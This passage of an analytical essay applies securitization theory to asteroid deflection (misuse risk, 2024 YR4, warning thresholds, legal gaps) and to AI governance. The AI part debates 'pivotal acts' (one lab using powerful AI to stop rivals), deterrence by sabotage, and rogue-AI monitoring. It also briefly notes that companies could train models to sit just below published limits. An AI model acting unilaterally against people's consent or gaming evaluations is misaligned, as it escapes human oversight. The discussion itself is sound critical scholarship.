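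The estimate of the natural impact risk has changed a great deal since 1994, when it was a statistical average over asteroids that mostly nobody had seen. Once astronomers find an asteroid and calculate its orbit, they can say whether it will hit the Earth in the next century or so, and nearly all will not. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison, 2005) reported that the survey had found about 60% of near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre and all of those wider than five, which may be the size needed to cause an extinction. None of these threatened the Earth for the next several centuries. In 2011, NASA announced that it had passed its goal of finding 90% of the one-kilometre class.

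| Large asteroids found and cleared | Risk that a perfect shield could still remove, and so the break-even chance of misuse | The same chance as one event in |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 1994 sum) | 2 in a million per year | 500,000 years |
| 60% (about 2004) | 0.8 in a million per year | 1.25 million years |
| 90% (by 2011) | 0.2 in a million per year | 5 million years |

These figures assume that the undiscovered asteroids are as dangerous, on average, as the ones already found. They exclude comets, which Sagan and Ostro thought might make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard. Comets from beyond the outermost planet give only a few months' warning, and the world probably could not have afforded a defence against them in 1994.

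The survey therefore strengthened the case against a standing shield for large asteroids. It removed most of the risk without deflecting any asteroids, so a much smaller chance of misuse now cancels the shield's remaining benefit. The catalogue also gives an attacker more known objects to choose from, although the total number of large asteroids turned out to be closer to 1,100 than 2,000.

Interest in deflection has shifted to smaller asteroids. In *Asteroid Impacts and Modern Civilization*, Harris, Boslough and colleagues (2015) put the chance of an impact by an object wider than 300 metres at about 1 in 70,000 per year, and thought it hard to justify public spending even on studying how to deal with one. They expected the next major impactor to be smaller, though perhaps still able to destroy a large city. An asteroid of that size, used as a weapon, would do roughly the same damage as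 existing nuclear weapons can.

### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, replied in detail to Sagan and Ostro in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. The charity argues that a large impact would kill the attacker's friends as well as enemies, wreck territory the attacker might want, and disrupt the climate for everyone. The attacker would also have to wait for a suitable asteroid and could use it only once. Other countries could see it coming, and the war might be over before it arrived.

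Aiming an asteroid is also harder than deflecting one, because an attacker has to hit a small target from a great distance, while a defender only has to make the asteroid miss. Anyone with similar technology could then push the asteroid off course again. Most attackers also have easier options. Founders Pledge quotes analysts at RAND, an American research organization, who thought asteroid weapons might be "of only academic interest" to countries with nuclear arsenals, since an impact would come months after the decision at best. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible could try to spread an engineered disease for far less money.

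Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, go further, writing that early fears of redirected asteroids "have mostly been discredited due to practical constraints". They base this on a 2019 chapter by Morrison and do not redo the calculation. They worry more about other uses of deflection equipment. A rocket built to ram an asteroid resembles an anti-satellite weapon, a laser that vaporizes rock can damage a satellite, and a nuclear explosive for planetary defence could serve as cover for a weapons programme. Such misuse is much more likely than asteroid bombardment, but it counts for less in the calculation because it would not end civilization by itself.

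Some of these replies depend on conditions that may not hold. Other countries would detect an asteroid attack only if somebody was watching and shared the data. Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone would pay to monitor nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away, and suggested that an attacker might hide the blasts behind the asteroid. Another country could deflect the asteroid again only if it had its own deflection system, and they thought it unrealistic to spread the technology widely as a counterweight. An asteroid's lack of military use would not deter someone like Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what his own people needed to survive. Founders Pledge concedes that states sometimes build weapons of doubtful use, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

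By contrast, Vision of Earth's *Asteroid Manipulation Poster* (2019), by Kyle Laskowski, Ben Harack and Alana Watson, argues that a greater ability to move asteroids favours attack, though it accepts that better detection gives defenders more time. Mining companies may want to bring asteroids close to the Earth, where an accident or a military strike could cause an asteroid or its fragments to hit the planet. Laskowski and colleagues propose banning anyone from putting an asteroid wider than 20 metres on a collision course with the Earth, and having an international agency inspect for compliance.

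In *Dark Skies* (2020), a book against settling space, political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that asteroid bombardment would become more plausible once people live beyond the Earth. Moving asteroids would be routine by then, and colonists on Mars could attack the Earth without ruining their own climate. They would also be closer to the main asteroid belt, and Mars's weaker gravity would make them easier to supply from space. Founders Pledge grants that the risk may rise, but expects such a civilization to have faster and more precise weapons, such as powerful lasers. Deudney's scenario is too distant to support Sagan and Ostro's fears about the next few decades, but it does show that the cost and difficulty of moving asteroids protect people only until someone has a commercial reason to overcome them.

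### NASA's test

On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moon about 150 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid. Neither body threatened the Earth. NASA chose a moon because astronomers could measure the effect of the crash by timing the moon's orbit. The orbit had taken almost 12 hours, and *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) reports that the impact changed that by 33 minutes, give or take one. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. Much of the extra push came from rock that the crash threw into space, and nobody could predict how much rock there would be.

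That uncertainty supports the claim that aiming an asteroid at the Earth is harder than deflecting one, since a bigger push than planned is usually acceptable in a deflection but not in an attempt to hit the Earth.

The test also shows that a small system would barely move a large asteroid. DART changed the moon's speed by less than three millimetres per second. By a rough calculation, the same push given 20 years before a predicted impact would move a free-flying asteroid of that size by about 5,000 kilometres, somewhat less than the Earth's radius. An asteroid one kilometre wide is about 300 times as heavy and would move less than 20 kilometres. NASA therefore demonstrated a defence against small asteroids without building anything close to the weapon that Sagan and Ostro feared, though a nuclear system strong enough to deflect large asteroids would be much closer to it.

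### Interest and alarm

Sagan and Ostro were suspicious of some of the people who wanted a shield. The idea of saving the Earth with nuclear weapons appealed to parts of the defence establishment at a time of shrinking budgets. They complained that nobody at a three-day Los Alamos workshop on intercepting asteroids had clearly stated that the technology might be dangerous. Morrison recalls in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* (2009) that Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, saw asteroids as a reason to build bigger bombs.

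An institution's interest in a proposal is a reason to check it carefully, but not to reject it. In this case, the two sides also overlapped. Canavan worked at Los Alamos and helped estimate the misuse ratio, but argued in *What Can We Do About It* that asteroid defence justified spending $50 million to $100 million a year and that deflection experiments were needed.

Sagan and Ostro worried most about a poorly informed public. A thorough survey would map the orbits of more than 30,000 objects and record thousands of passes closer than the Moon before it found one about to hit the Earth. They feared that people alarmed by these passes would demand protection against "even nonexistent threats". In the theory's terms, better telescopes would give securitizing actors a steady supply of frightening examples. In early 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4, which at first had a 1.3% chance of hitting the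 Earth in 2032, drew heavy media coverage, and China reportedly advertised for planetary defence experts. Further observations soon ruled out the danger.

### The case for waiting

Sagan and Ostro's fear that a tyrant or fanatic would turn an asteroid on the Earth looks much weaker than it did in 1994, but it has not been discredited. The replies show that an asteroid would be a bad choice of weapon for almost anyone. By the current calculation, however, a shield against large asteroids requires the yearly chance of misuse to be below 1 in 5 million. The replies do not show that the chance is that low, nor did Sagan and Ostro show that it is higher.

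Their advice to wait does not depend on settling this, as long as large asteroids can be detected decades before impact. It is less convincing for comets and small asteroids, which may leave too little time to design and test a system from scratch. Kendal and colleagues compare preparing a defence in advance to vaccination, which people accept before they know whether they will be exposed to the disease. Small tests like DART provide some of that preparation and barely increase the danger of a civilization-ending attack.

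If an asteroid deflection system is built, limiting how hard it can push asteroids is safer than making a rule about how to use it. A rule that defines only asteroids on course for the Earth as threats restrains operators who obey it, but not a government that seizes the system or hackers who take it over. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an online version of the Founders Pledge essay, finds such a hijacking a serious possibility only during a large deflection or test. Building each interceptor only after astronomers have found the particular asteroid it is meant for would keep those occasions rare.

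Deflecting an asteroid would endanger some people even if the operators were honest. When astronomers first predict an impact, they can say only that it will happen somewhere along a narrow corridor, which may cross several countries. A deflection moves the likely impact point along that corridor and then off the Earth. If the push falls short, the asteroid may land on people who had been safe. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls this the "Real Deflection Dilemma". It would arise on any mission to deflect an asteroid from the Earth, so somebody would have to decide whether to accept that risk on other people's behalf.

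## Who declares an asteroid threat and who may act

Nobody yet has the authority to decide whether to act against a threatening asteroid. Space agencies and astronomers have agreed only on when an asteroid is dangerous enough to warn people about and plan for, and they have published a few numerical thresholds for this.

Two bodies apply these numbers. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) consists of observatories, space institutions and individual astronomers who find asteroids and work out whether any will hit the Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists of space agencies that prepare options for deflecting an asteroid. The UN General Assembly endorsed plans for both in 2013, but their members pay for the work. NASA coordinates IAWN, and the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs SMPAG. IAWN had 81 members and SMPAG had 20 by October 2025, according to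 SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

### Three thresholds

SMPAG accepted the thresholds at a meeting in Vienna in February 2017. Its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* gives the numbers and the reasons for them.

| Action | Predicted impact | Probability | Size of asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | At any time | Above 1% | Above 10 metres |
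| Preparation on the ground begins | Within 20 years | Above 10% | Above 20 metres |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Within 50 years | Above 1% | Above 50 metres |

IAWN warns about objects as small as ten metres because their fragments, or the blast as they break up, could reach the ground. The 1% figure is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Preparation on the ground starts only at a 10% chance of impact because it depends on knowing roughly which places are at risk. The 20-metre limit reflects the explosion of an 18-metre asteroid over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, which injured more than 1,500 people. Mission planning can start 50 years ahead because a spacecraft may first have to visit the asteroid to study it.

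The thresholds define the threat and the evidence required, but they cover only the first steps of a response. They do not authorize anyone to launch a spacecraft or evacuate a city, however high the probability of impact.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had passed closest to the Earth two days earlier and was already moving away. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reconstructs what followed. Centres at NASA and ESA and a third in Italy, called NEODyS, calculate impact risks independently. They first estimated a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The 1.3% that many accounts give as the initial figure came a month later.

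Radar might have ruled out an impact almost at once, but the one suitable radar still working could reach the asteroid only until about 29 December, before astronomers had confirmed that it deserved attention. Astronomers had to follow the asteroid with larger and larger telescopes as it faded. By 21 January the three centres' estimates of the impact probability ranged from about 0.5% to 1%, and on 27 January all three passed 1%.

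Two days later IAWN issued its first warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which put the probability of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres. The asteroid could hit somewhere along a corridor from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia, and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. IAWN also noted that the asteroid would almost certainly miss. The UN's space office passed the warning to member states on 30 January.

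Kelly Fast, the NASA official who coordinates IAWN, sent the warning after NASA's head of science had approved it and IAWN's steering committee had worked on the text. An American agency therefore had a large part in deciding when the world was formally told. But it could hardly have kept the danger secret, because the European centres had reached the same result and posted their figures.

SMPAG then had to decide whether to start planning a mission. The probability and date of impact met its threshold, but the size estimate ranged from below to above the 50-metre minimum. When only an asteroid's brightness is known, the rule is to assume a dark surface and therefore a large body, and 2024 YR4 qualified on that assumption. SMPAG met on 5 February and concluded that it was "premature" to recommend specific missions. Borzych explains that the thresholds are non-binding guidance, and that the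 agencies expected to lose little by waiting until April or May for more observations.

On 18 February NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1%, while ESA's stood at 2.8% and the Italian centre's at 2.3%. New measurements brought NASA's estimate below 1% within about two days. On 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the probability of impact at 0.004% and said the asteroid posed no significant risk to Earth for the next century.

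It remained possible for another year that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032. The chance had risen to 4.3% by June 2025, when the asteroid was too faint to follow. The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4* reports that NASA used James Webb Space Telescope images to rule out this impact too on 5 March 2026. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon. The thresholds had not covered lunar impacts, so IAWN had to decide whether to extend them. IAWN (2026) concluded that a lunar impact needs no formal alert, though IAWN may notify higher levels if people are at risk.

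### Why the odds rise before they collapse

Reporters kept asking why the probability of an impact changed when the asteroid's path did not. It changed because it depends on what astronomers know about the path. Suppose their observations show only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. If the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, is on that line, the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If the next observations shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero.

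Astronomers should therefore expect the probability of impact to rise for a while, even for an asteroid that will narrowly miss. If their figures are accurate, one in every 100 asteroids that reach 1% will hit. No more than ten of those 100 should ever reach 10%, because one in ten asteroids at that level will hit, and only one of the 100 will.

About 99 of every 100 asteroids that just reach the warning threshold will therefore turn out to be harmless. People who do not expect this may take each all-clear as proof that the astronomers exaggerated. The problem will grow as astronomers find more asteroids. Borzych reports that two new observatories, the Vera Rubin Observatory and NASA's NEO Surveyor, should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do.

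If the asteroid had faded from view with its probability still at 3%, the choice would have been much harder. Astronomers could not have observed it again from the ground until 2028, four years before the possible impact. IAWN (2025) planned to issue another notice in that case. A NASA team later calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have reached the asteroid in February 2027 to inspect it, but the team's leader thought nobody could currently prepare such a mission so quickly. Waiting for better data was reasonable in February 2025, but each further year would have ruled out some possible responses.

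### No duty to warn or to act

Johnson (2025), in *Security, policy, and legal challenges of planetary defense*, finds no clear rule of international law that requires a state to look for dangerous asteroids, warn others about them or stop them. The nearest precedent for a duty to warn is a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice, which held that Albania should have told foreign ships about a minefield in its waters. Johnson considers it uncertain whether this principle could extend to asteroids. SMPAG's legal working group thinks a state must try to protect its own people but has no obligation to help other states in any particular way.

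SMPAG's recommendations are not binding, even on its members. Kendal and colleagues observe that when the asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared, the public saw "the activation of a plan to make a plan". In October 2025 SMPAG still had only a draft plan of action for a credible threat and had not finished its criteria for choosing where to aim a deflection.

Those criteria would determine which countries bear the risk if a deflection falls short. If astronomers had predicted that 2024 YR4 would hit West Africa, a push would have moved the likely impact point either east across Africa and the Arabian Sea towards India, or west across the Atlantic towards South America, depending on its direction. SMPAG's lawyers call shifting risk this way "extremely problematic", according to Kendal and colleagues. But a rule against it could forbid nearly every deflection, since a spacecraft may fail partway through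 any attempt.

The countries in the corridor would have had little say. Johnson's list of SMPAG members includes no agency from Africa or South America, although Brazil had applied to join. Pakistan was a member, but India was still an observer in October 2025. Several members, including China, Russia and Japan, had nobody on the legal working group.

A country that acts also takes on a legal risk it could avoid by doing nothing. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the Earth's surface, even if nobody was at fault. An asteroid is not a space object under the convention, so it is unclear whether the convention covers a city hit by an asteroid after a failed deflection. Kendal and colleagues fear that this uncertainty will discourage rescue missions. Acting also carries a moral risk, because many people blame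 someone who redirects a danger more than someone who lets it take its course.

### Nuclear explosives and the law

For a very large asteroid, or one discovered late, a nuclear explosion may be the only method powerful enough. Kendal and colleagues report that SMPAG's legal group considers a device built for this purpose to be a nuclear weapon. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in outer space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits stationing nuclear weapons there, so a stockpile kept in orbit for emergencies would violate it. Lawyers could argue that a device sent straight to an asteroid is not stationed in space, but the 1963 treaty would still prohibit the explosion.

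Kendal and colleagues suggest a narrower reading of the test ban. Governments adopted it to keep radioactive material out of the human environment, after an American test in 1962 damaged satellites and disrupted power and communications. An explosion in deep space would not threaten that environment in the same way. They admit that this may not persuade everyone, and the treaty's wording counts against their reading, because it names outer space without distinguishing near from far. They also point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows peaceful nuclear explosions. But other governments would need a way to confirm that a device was peaceful.

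A government could instead admit the breach and plead necessity. International law can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if it did not seriously harm the essential interests of others. A large asteroid a few months from impact would fit the first condition well. A smaller one ten years away, with a 5% chance of hitting, would not obviously be an imminent peril, although deflecting it that early would take much less force. The plea could fail on the second condition, because a failed deflection might shift the impact to another country and destroy a city there.

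Under the necessity plea, the endangered government also makes the first judgement, much as Schmitt's sovereign decides on the exception. Kendal and colleagues expect that a country facing an impact would act alone if it could not rely on others, but they warn that depending on necessity could damage global security. They prefer standards agreed in advance, or a single exception approved by the UN Security Council, though a permanent member could veto it.

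### Proposals for an agreement

Kendal and colleagues propose a new agreement with some enforceable duties and general principles, leaving room to negotiate over each asteroid. Companies and individuals with useful equipment could take part as well as states. Countries that cannot launch spacecraft would be represented, and the regions most directly threatened would have a right to request and receive help. Civilian and military bodies would both oversee technology that could also be used as a weapon. Kendal and colleagues would not amend the Outer Space Treaty, because reopening it could invite unrelated political changes.

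Johnson makes four narrower proposals. Governments should fund asteroid defence as a public service, separately from planetary science. They should accept an explicit duty to warn any threatened state, whatever their relations with it. They should clarify when a country able to deflect an asteroid must protect others, and settle in advance whether nuclear and other methods are legal. The duty to warn also has military value. Some witnesses at Chelyabinsk thought they were seeing a nuclear strike, and a government that had received no warning could make the same mistake.

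The two proposals differ most on who should pay for the damage if a deflection fails. Johnson would shield a state from liability if it acted without negligence or malice, which would encourage action but could leave victims without compensation. Kendal and colleagues suggest that if SMPAG's members adopted a detailed plan by consensus, they might all count as having procured the launch and so share the liability. Shared liability would give victims more governments to claim from, but Kendal and colleagues concede that current law probably does not support it. Requiring consensus would also let any member block the plan while the asteroid approached. Neither proposal sets a probability at which a mission should launch, or a voting rule for deciding where to push the asteroid.

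### How far outsiders can correct the definition

The data on 2024 YR4 were public, so anyone who could calculate an orbit could check the evidence, and people outside the official bodies sometimes added to it. At least 63 observatories and other instruments contributed more than 500 published observations, including some from an amateur in Japan. The three centres used different methods and compared their results. Japan's space agency reached similar figures with its own software.

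Astronomers also rejected some evidence, but for reasons others could examine. They dismissed a supposed 2018 image of the asteroid because the asteroid would have been too faint for the telescope to detect. IAWN's *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025) recommends peer review before anyone relies on an asteroid's absence from an old photograph, since a mistake could wrongly rule out an impact.

The agencies controlled public statements more tightly than data. NASA asked some outside organizations to match its messages and advised against posting maps of possible impact sites, because the uncertainties were still large. An amateur published a fairly accurate map anyway, and a newspaper redrew it to include countries not on the original. NASA's caution was partly justified, but people living in the corridor had an interest in knowing where it ran, and IAWN's warning had already named the regions.

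Public data were only part of the reason people accepted the all-clear so readily. Another was that nobody profits from letting an asteroid hit the Earth. Climate data are also public, and many independent groups analyse them, but governments still disagree about what to do, partly because powerful industries profit from fossil fuels. Weapons laboratories and space agencies may gain from public alarm about an asteroid, but they cannot easily sustain it once anyone can calculate that the asteroid will miss. Astronomers can also publish the threshold for a warning without affecting the asteroid's course.

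Other threats lack one or more of these advantages. A natural virus has no supporters, but the government of the country where it first spreads may hide the early cases. Terrorists adapt to what they learn about surveillance, so officials keep much of the evidence secret. Most Americans could not check the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. AI companies hold much of the data about their own models and could train them to stay just below a published limit. Disputes about AI may also last longer, because there is no set date when everyone will be able to see who was right.

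Outsiders can challenge the calculations for a particular asteroid much more easily than the thresholds. SMPAG's members adopted the thresholds and now list that work as completed, so a country outside the group would have to join or persuade members to reopen it. As long as the thresholds trigger only warnings and planning, excluding other countries does limited harm. It would matter far more once someone proposed to push an asteroid, because the countries along its risk corridor (the strip of places it could hit) would have opposing interests in which way to push it.

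## Pivotal acts: stopping rival AI projects in the name of survival

Some AI safety researchers have argued that one group might have to carry out a "pivotal act" without asking anyone. This is a single action, usually using powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Deflecting an asteroid may put bystanders at risk, but nobody owns the asteroid or wants it to arrive, whereas stopping an AI project means acting against people who own the equipment, usually believe their work is safe, and may have their government's support.

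### Why one careful project would not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes the best-known case for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches people at nearly all mental work. Yudkowsky expects that the first sufficiently powerful system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so its builders would get no second try.

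Yudkowsky thinks one company holding back would achieve little, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that groups with less and less computing power will follow. Even if all the large developers held back together, he thinks they would only delay the disaster, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. Building only weak, safe systems fails for the same reason. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but owning one does not stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later.

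He concludes that while only one or a few projects have AGI, one of them must use it to do something big enough to stop the rest. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. He uses this example to show roughly how much power the task would take, and does not advocate it.

Many people have looked for a gentler pivotal act, but Yudkowsky holds that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop determined rivals. In his view, people can't stop every rival without AI's help because their opponents are about as capable as they are. The act therefore needs an AI that can do things its builders could not have worked out themselves, and such an AI is dangerous if anything is wrong with it.

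This argument assumes that the opponents won't change their minds. If enough governments came to share Yudkowsky's fear, they could restrict AI development with inspectors and laws. He allows for this when he mentions a worldwide halt, but in 2022 he saw little sign of one, because the heads of some large AI developers openly scorned talk of safety.

The term "pivotal act" can mislead because its definition assumes success. Researchers once called any event "pivotal" if it would settle humanity's long-term future, even through extinction, but by late 2021 they had narrowed the word to events with good outcomes. If a group attempted a pivotal act and lost control of its AI, it would cause the catastrophe it had hoped to prevent, and nobody could be sure of the outcome beforehand.

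### An emergency with no audience

Most parts of securitization theory are easy to match to a pivotal act. Humanity is the referent object, and the threat is every other project that might build AGI. The builder of the first AGI is the securitizing actor, and forcible prevention is the extraordinary measure. This definition of the threat leaves out the first builder's own project, although by Yudkowsky's account that project could also kill everyone. He writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the alternative is almost certain extinction. Someone who considers extinction unlikely would find that risk appalling but would have no say in whether to take it.

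Pivotal acts lack the audience that securitization theory expects to accept or reject a claim of existential threat. Yudkowsky writes that all known pivotal acts lie outside the "Overton Window", the range of policies that the public will consider, and he expects them to stay there. An AI builder who agreed would expect the public to refuse, and so would have little reason to ask for its approval.

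A pivotal act is therefore hard to classify as failed securitization, because a move fails only when somebody makes a claim and an audience rejects it. The public essay *AGI Ruin* could count as a securitizing move, but Yudkowsky wrote it mainly for people already concerned about AI safety, who cannot authorize anyone to destroy other people's property. A defender of the theory could instead treat the builder's staff as the audience, since some of them would have to agree to give the AI its instructions. But then any conspiracy whose members agreed with one another would count as securitization.

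A pivotal act is more accurately described as plain force that the people who carry it out justify in the language of security. Leaders normally seek an audience's acceptance partly because, as Wæver pointed out, they need forces that will obey. An AI capable of a pivotal act would supply the force without soldiers or officials who might refuse, so its operators would no longer have the practical reason to persuade anyone.

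A pivotal act might still be justified. People forgive a neighbour who breaks down a door to put out a fire, but they can usually see the fire damage afterwards. If a pivotal act succeeded, the catastrophe would never happen, and the people whose projects it destroyed could go on believing those projects had been harmless.

### What the intention does to other people

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published two replies to this way of thinking in 2022. In the second, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak action would be enough, but argues that if every sufficient action is dangerous, no single institution should plan to take one.

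Critch's objections mostly concern the time before the act, so they apply even if the act would have worked. A laboratory that intends to disable everyone else's equipment gives other people reason to fear that it will destroy the world by mistake. Other laboratories then become desperate to carry out their own version first, which speeds up the race the plan was supposed to end. A state that learned of a company's plan to act inside its borders would also have good reason to shut the company down, or attack it, before the AI was ready.

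Intending to carry out a pivotal act also damages the laboratory itself. It would have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property rights and national borders. Its chief executive would then have to worry that one of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the laboratory in the name of some greater good. Critch thinks these side effects might outweigh the benefits of the act or prevent it altogether. He offers no historical cases, but his argument depends only on ordinary caution by rivals, who cannot check whether the laboratory's motives are good or its AI is safe.

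Critch still wants the world to change course, but through what he calls a pivotal process, in which many institutions each carry out a part. His example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with a network of devices that shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Imposing this system would be a pivotal act if one institution did it alone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts in their own jurisdictions. He concedes that coordinating many parties is usually harder and does not predict that they will succeed. But he expects them to meet less resistance, because nobody would be threatening to change the whole world at once.

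Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He suspected the plan would require something like a global dictatorship, and said he had chosen his own blunt example to be frank about how frightening such plans are. The main doubt about pivotal processes, which his questions raise, is that agreement among governments may be even harder to achieve than the act it would replace.

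Other commenters raised problems that any AI shield would face. One asked how often the system would strike a harmless target, and what it would do if its equipment were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. Another argued that software that could recognize a rogue AI would have to process many kinds of data and accept regular updates, and that a very capable AI could probably hack software that complex.

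Dividing the work among many builders leaves open who defines the threat, but it gives the plan an audience, because each state and company has to accept the claim of a threat before it will install its part. A pivotal process can therefore fail in the ordinary way, through refusal. The drawback is that a single country's refusal leaves a gap, which is enough for disaster if Yudkowsky is right about how quickly the technology spreads. But his objection also applies to his own proposal. If a jointly built system would need that much coercion, a single laboratory would need at least as much, and nobody could restrain it.

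### When each state decides for itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a version for governments called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because both would be destroyed.

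Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Rivals could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying. The paper contrasts this plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), with pivotal acts. States could carry out MAIM without superintelligence, and its purpose is to prevent any of them from gaining a monopoly, while a pivotal act would leave one builder in charge. The referent object also differs, because each state acts to save itself. MAIM is thus meant to restrain an arms race through the same national narrative that Sears blamed for such races.

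Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a state disrupts a rival's project as soon as it perceives an imminent threat. One state's perception is enough to trigger disruption, so the most easily alarmed state capable of it in effect sets the limit for everybody. Suppose five states can disable a project, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of wrongly judging it a threat. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10% a year.

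Hendrycks and Khoja do name one activity that would justify disruption, the fully automated AI research that Amodei's proposed US law would also prevent. But they deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They point out that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and that no rival has tested that threshold. They add that laws also rely on loose words such as "reasonable". A court, however, hears both sides before it decides what was reasonable, whereas under MAIM the state that feels threatened interprets the rule and enforces it.

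Analysts at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it is self-defence, because the state seeking total dominance is the one using coercion. They expect governments to have little trouble justifying such attacks at home and abroad once officials grasp what superintelligence would mean. In the theory's terms, they are predicting an audience's acceptance before anyone has sought it. The targeted state can also claim self-defence. It may see a company building a product, not a bid for world domination, and would then regard an attack on that company as aggression.

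### What a rival can see

MAIM is stable only if states can detect and stop a dangerous project before it can be completed in secret. Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, doubt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this condition will last. Training an advanced model currently takes many thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. If a little extra training became enough to make an existing model dangerous, rivals might get no warning. States would also need security in their AI projects that was strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival governments look in and interfere. The victim of each act of sabotage would also learn how to prevent the next, until the threat no longer worked.

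Even good information about chips can mislead. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials ordering an attack because they see China stockpiling advanced chips, which are actually for a national cloud computing service. Governments can also miss a rival's progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US policymakers with a strong model that it had built cheaply, partly through better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. Arnold fears that each government will conclude that its rival is about to strike and decide to strike first.

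In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think deterrence could slow AI development for a while but not stop it for good, since better chips and algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They also expect important projects to become much better protected. If covert interference no longer worked, states could threaten only military attack, and a government that misjudged what a data centre was doing could start a nuclear crisis.

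Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's most telling point for securitization theory is that the leading states "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". A government that doubts AI's importance, or doubts that its rivals take it seriously, will not expect an attack and so will not hold back. MAIM therefore needs an audience, made up of the governments it threatens. These governments do not have to agree that their own projects are dangerous, but they must be convinced that someone else thinks so and will act on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which is riskier.

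In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of attack to win the right to inspect each other's projects, but without inspections they cannot know when to carry out the threat. He also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a state that believed its survival depended on winning. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI programmes, which slowed both but never stopped either. He acknowledges that this is a small sample of people playing a game. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That line would be easier for outsiders to monitor, but it would also delay many useful applications of AI.

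Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened states will spy on each other and consider sabotage whatever scholars recommend, so it is better for those states to agree on warnings and gradual steps. They also think that automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. The first point is fair, and critics who list the risks of deterrence should compare them with those of an unregulated race. But a government that plans and announces sabotage also makes it easier to carry out by mistake. The second point depends on a forecast, and a state that fears a faster breakthrough will not wait to see whether the forecast is right.

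### A halt agreed beforehand

Barnett and Scher prefer that governments agree on how to define the threat before anyone enforces that definition. They propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor advanced AI development and stop it if governments decide to. They expect the Off Switch to lead to a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades, until researchers have good reason to believe that development can safely resume.

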